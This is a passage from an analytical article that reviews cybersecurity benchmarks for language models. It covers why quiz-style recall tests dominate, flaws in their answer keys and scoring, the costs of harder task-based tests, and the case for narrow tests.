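*CAIBench* compares quiz scores with results on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. It concludes that models are good at knowledge, where they score 70% to 89%, and bad at execution, where they score 20% to 50%. But choosing easier or harder challenges could close or widen that gap. The same problem affects the gap that Patir and colleagues calculate by subtracting coding scores from knowledge scores.

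The four models with results on both CyberMetric and Cybench scored between 87% and 89% on CyberMetric, which hardly separates them, but solved between 10% and 31% of Cybench's 35 challenges. GPT-5 ranked last of the four on CyberMetric but second on Cybench. Two of the four are the benchmark makers' own models, and four models are too few for a meaningful correlation.

No published study seems to correlate quiz scores with vulnerability-detection scores across a range of models. The gap-filling experiment comes closest, but it has the flaws described above. Existing results don't suggest a close link. Qwen3 8B scored below GPT-5 on all ten of Yang and colleagues' tests, but on Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, it had a slightly higher net score than GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-5.

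## Why recall and narrow tasks are so common

In presenting BASKET, Siddiq and colleagues argue that security benchmarks stay at the lower levels of Bloom's taxonomy. They name four that mostly test factual recall: CyberBench, CyberMetric, SecEval and SecQA. Five others, CyberSecEval, LLMSecEval, SecurityEval, PythonSecurityEval and eyeballvul, set applied tasks, but the paper criticizes them for not separating levels of skill and for having no controlled tests of judging or designing a system.

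Siddiq and colleagues don't report sorting any of the items by Bloom level. Their table gives each benchmark's category and number of tasks, but not a Bloom level.

### Where the list came from

The benchmarks come from *When LLMs Meet Cybersecurity*, a literature review by Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2024) that covers more than 300 works. Its list of benchmarks was meant to help developers choose a model to train further on security text, not to be complete. The list has three main groups: security knowledge, secure code generation and IT operations.

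BASKET's table keeps the first two groups but places some benchmarks oddly. It lists Eyeballvul under secure code generation, although models tested on it only look for flaws in existing code. The same category includes DebugBench, a set of 4,253 general programming bugs. The secure code generation label also fits only part of CyberSecEval. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) covers eight risks, including automated social engineering (manipulating people) and autonomous attacks.

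CyberBench supplies about four-fifths of the items in the table's knowledge category, although several of its datasets test summarising or labelling rather than recall.

The table also leaves out some of the tests in the review. Two of them, Cybench and the NYU CTF dataset, consist of hacking challenges that a model can rarely solve by recalling one fact, so including them would have weakened the criticism. Including NetEval and OpsEval, two large question sets on running networks and IT systems, would probably have strengthened it.

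The age of the list is a bigger problem. BASKET came out at the end of 2025 but took its list from a 2024 review, so it omits BaxBench and CWEval. BaxBench is the more serious omission because its tasks require a working application, which leaves the model at least some decisions about how to build it.

### How far the charge holds now

The charge is right about CyberMetric, which Berriche and colleagues found to be more than 95% knowledge questions. It is less clearly right about SecEval, which was not among the benchmarks they found to be that lopsided. They classed more than 95% of AthenaBench's questions as analytical.

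That label is generous, however, because the instructions to the classifying models gave matching a flaw to a CWE number as an example of analysis. A model can sometimes do that by remembering which number goes with a phrase. More than a third of AthenaBench's questions are multiple-choice, so the classifiers must have counted most of those as analytical too.

Multiple-choice questions can require reasoning. Yang and colleagues describe a private set of 200 questions about how entries in MITRE's catalogues of weaknesses and attack patterns are related, and rate 96% of them as reasoning-intensive. The developers were rating their own test, but the rating has some support from GPT-5's scores, which were 64% on these questions and 94% on a CyberMetric quiz.

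The criticism that benchmarks mostly test recall and narrow tasks applies less to those from 2025 and 2026. Large quizzes still appear, including RedSage, which has 30,000 questions, but several benchmarks now use whole applications and repositories, and others require an investigation. In *SecRespond* (2026), an agent examines a snapshot of a computer's disk after a break-in and reports what happened and how to repair the damage. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) sets incident-analysis tasks that combine several pieces of evidence, some of them harmless.

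Tests of design are still rare, and the imbalance is hard to correct. Even in BASKET, only 38 of the 1,172 tasks, about 3%, are at the "evaluate" and "create" levels.

Siddiq and colleagues also acknowledge that scholars have criticised Bloom's taxonomy as too rigid and poorly supported by psychological evidence, and they use it only as a framework for designing tasks. That is reasonable, but it weakens the complaint that other benchmarks don't separate the levels. A secure coding test isn't defective just because its tasks aren't sorted by Bloom level, though it is a problem if people take the score as evidence of design skill.

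### Plentiful questions and cheap marking

Quiz questions are easy to get. To find material for BASKET's lowest level, Siddiq and colleagues searched Google for "Software Security MCQ" and collected 1,413 questions from the top five websites. They kept the 124 that fitted their subject and added 142 from online courses. They had 12 tasks for the highest level, all from a course that one of them teaches.

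Language models have made questions even more plentiful, because they can turn the many statements in a standard or textbook into questions and answers. Keppler and colleagues note that SecEval, SecQA and CyberMetric were all made this way. Textbooks contain much less material for questions about specific situations, such as whether a particular hospital should put its booking system and patient records on separate networks.

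Using models to write questions can't fully explain why recall is so common, because people wrote the security questions in MMLU, which dates from 2020. Models can also write tasks that aren't quizzes. GPT-5 wrote the applications and attacks for AutoBaxBuilder, and people needed only about 15 minutes to check each scenario. Automatic writing favours recall mainly because a person can check a fact quickly, and that advantage shrinks when a program can check the harder tasks.

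Recall and narrow tasks are also common because they are easier to mark. Bean and colleagues found that 40.7% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used only exact matching, while 1.8% used only human ratings. They point out that multiple-choice answers are easy to score but rarely resemble real use, and that free text is more realistic but harder to evaluate. In security, human marking may also be inconsistent, since BASKET's two markers agreed only moderately.

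Automated marking still needs some care. SecEval's script limited each reply to five tokens, but Microsoft's Azure service required a limit of at least 16, so every request that Berriche and colleagues sent to GPT-5.4 failed. The script then searched the error messages for answer letters and gave the model a score of 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

### Ready-made answers

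Security has unusually many public records that can serve as answer keys. A CVE record often includes a weakness type, a severity vector and a link to the fix, all of which a benchmark developer can use without hiring an expert. Berriche and colleagues chose to audit security benchmarks partly because so many answers can be checked against CVE, CWE and similar sources.

The answer keys contain mistakes. In the same audit, an automated checker with web search examined 998 questions on which most models disagreed with the key and confirmed 238 errors. Because only these suspicious questions were checked, the error rate across all 48,662 questions is far below 24%. The confirmed errors make up about 0.5% of the total, and the unchecked questions may contain more.

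No similar catalogue exists for good designs, because the right design depends on an organisation's staff, budget and legal duties. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a design works, because even a badly designed system will go unbreached if nobody attacks it.

The catalogues' answer keys can also support tests of more than recall. Wu and colleagues started most of LSCBench's scenarios from CVE records, using the known flaw to build an attack and the known repair to check that a secure solution exists. Turning the same record into a one-line quiz question would take almost no work. The popularity of recall therefore depends on both the catalogues and how easily they can be turned into questions.

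### Shared tests

A new score means little without other scores to compare it with. A developer who runs CyberMetric can compare the result with those of dozens of models, which isn't possible with a better test that nobody else has run. Old benchmarks therefore stay in use after their weaknesses are well known.

The habit is much older than language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) traces it to the "common task" method, in which researchers train systems on one part of a dataset and compare their accuracy on another. DARPA, the US defence research agency, adopted the method in the late 1980s. Public tests of this kind let outsiders repeat and verify results, which was an improvement on developers' own descriptions of their systems.

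Developers sometimes reuse benchmarks from outside security. Weerawardhena and colleagues tested their security model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, to get a fuller picture of its abilities, though they conceded that the test isn't directly related to security. A drop in arithmetic would have been a warning that the extra training had damaged the model. Test makers also reuse each other's work, and Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reuse data from existing ones.

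The comparisons are less reliable than they look, because developers who report scores on the same quiz may have used different instructions and marking rules. When Berriche and colleagues ran ten models under one standard set of both, all except GPT-5.4 moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

### What a harder test costs

Published figures on human labour allow a rough comparison. The LSCBench row assumes that the experts reviewed every scenario that reached them.

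| Benchmark | Human work counted | Hours | Items | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric | Checking quiz questions | Over 200 | 10,000 questions | 1.2 minutes |
| CSEBenchmark | Checking and correcting quiz questions | 772 | 11,050 questions | 4.2 minutes |
| LSCBench | Reviewing task specifications | 89 to 200 | 267 scenarios | 20 to 45 minutes |
| ACSE-Eval | Expert work on the whole dataset | Over 2,500 | 100 system designs | 25 hours |

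The rows count different kinds of work, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The LSCBench figure is also far too low as a total because it leaves out the work done before the review. Five security experts built 100 Java scenarios by hand from flaws in their companies' code. They also rewrote the functional and security tests for 226 public vulnerabilities, with help from an AI agent. Wu and colleagues don't say how long this took.

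They started with 326 candidate scenarios and kept 150, which sounds as if more than half had failed. Most had not:

| Step | Scenarios left |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 326 |
| Functional and security tests work | 315 |
| Tasks work at all three scopes | 267 |
| Specifications pass review | 254 |
| Final trial runs succeed | 247 |
| Selected for balance | 150 |

About a quarter of the software environments failed a check, and the experts left out another 97 to balance the languages and cover the most important weaknesses. Still, each failure wasted a complete software environment, whereas a quiz maker who finds a faulty question loses one line of text.

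High costs also keep the harder tests small, which makes their scores less precise. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent items right, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A researcher who needs to show that a new model is two points better than the last one has a practical reason to use a large quiz, because more questions give a smaller margin of error. GPT-4o's score of 88.9% on the 10,000 CyberMetric questions has a 95% margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. For Claude Fable 5's 25.1% on LSCBench's 450 tasks, the margin would be 4 points if the tasks were independent, but it is larger because they come in groups of three that share a vulnerability. A score of 50% on 100 threat models would have a margin of almost 10 points.

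### Faults that security shares with other fields

Bean and colleagues' review helps show which of these problems are specific to security. For the review, 29 experts read 445 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, 53.4% offered at least some evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

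Convenience sampling, or taking items from whatever data is easy to get, was also common. It was the only method in 12.3% of the benchmarks and one of several in another 27.0%. Convenient items may differ from the rest in ways that affect the score. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A good result on it is weak evidence of skill at arithmetic with awkward numbers. Practice questions that candidates remember from a Cisco exam have a similar bias.

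The percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same articles agreed only moderately. Berriche and colleagues also point out that the review includes no cybersecurity benchmarks, so it can't show whether security does better or worse than average. It does show that weak statistics, convenient data and artificial tasks are widespread in fields that don't use CVE records. Saturation is also widespread. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 popular benchmarks.

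Evidence on security benchmarks is thinner. In *MEQA*, Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues (2025) developed a method for grading question-and-answer benchmarks and tried it on several security benchmarks, using both people and language models as graders. According to *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), *MEQA* found weaknesses that included limited representativeness and low statistical stability. One would expect these faults from the general review.

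The large stock of official labels and the presence of an opponent are more specific to security. Unlike a mathematics problem, an attacker responds to the answer by looking for whatever the designer forgot, so even a good answer key for a design task can go out of date.

### The case for narrow tests

Some of what critics call narrowness is good practice. Bean and colleagues advise test makers to measure each part of a complex ability separately and to keep unrelated skills from affecting the score. A test on a whole application measures several skills at once, so an agent that fails an LSCBench task may have lacked knowledge of the defence, missed the danger, or been unable to build the program at all.

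With narrow tasks, researchers can tell such causes apart. On CWEval's short functions, models got signature checks wrong far more often in Go than in Python, probably because of how the libraries are designed. In a large application, many other differences could have hidden that result.

Several long attack tests listed in *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) also record more than the final outcome. PentestEval scores each stage of a simulated break-in separately, and ExploitBench divides the exploitation of a flaw into steps of increasing difficulty. Without intermediate scores, an agent that fails at the first step of a network takeover would get the same result as one that fails at the last.

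Narrow tests are also easier to repeat, at least in principle. Anyone can rerun a quiz in an afternoon for a few dollars, while one successful run on AISI's Zero Energy network took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours. But from the documentation alone, Berriche and colleagues could not reproduce 44 of 72 settings across the eight benchmarks. Publishing the full script would fix most of these gaps and take almost no extra work.

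Sometimes a narrow skill is all that matters. A company that wants a model to attach CWE numbers to incoming vulnerability reports should test it on that task, and has no reason to reject it for writing poor threat models. A developer choosing among 30 models to train further can use a quiz to discard the worst 20. The same quiz score is misleading when an announcement presents it as proof of "cybersecurity expertise".

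Running many narrow tests doesn't fully solve this. Kearns argues that combining several imperfect benchmarks should estimate an ability better than any one of them, because their errors partly cancel out. That works only if the errors differ. Ten quizzes made from the same catalogues all leave out design, so their average doesn't measure it either. Kearns also found that the main factor behind general benchmark scores can be little more than a proxy for model size, which may be part of the reason so many security tests seem to measure one thing.

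Connecting narrow tests would be more useful than adding more of them. BASKET partly does this by using the same 100 pieces of vulnerable code at three levels, so researchers can check whether a model that identifies a flaw can also explain how to exploit it and then repair it. The threat models and course projects use different material, so researchers can't follow the same flaw up to the levels where the decline is supposed to begin.
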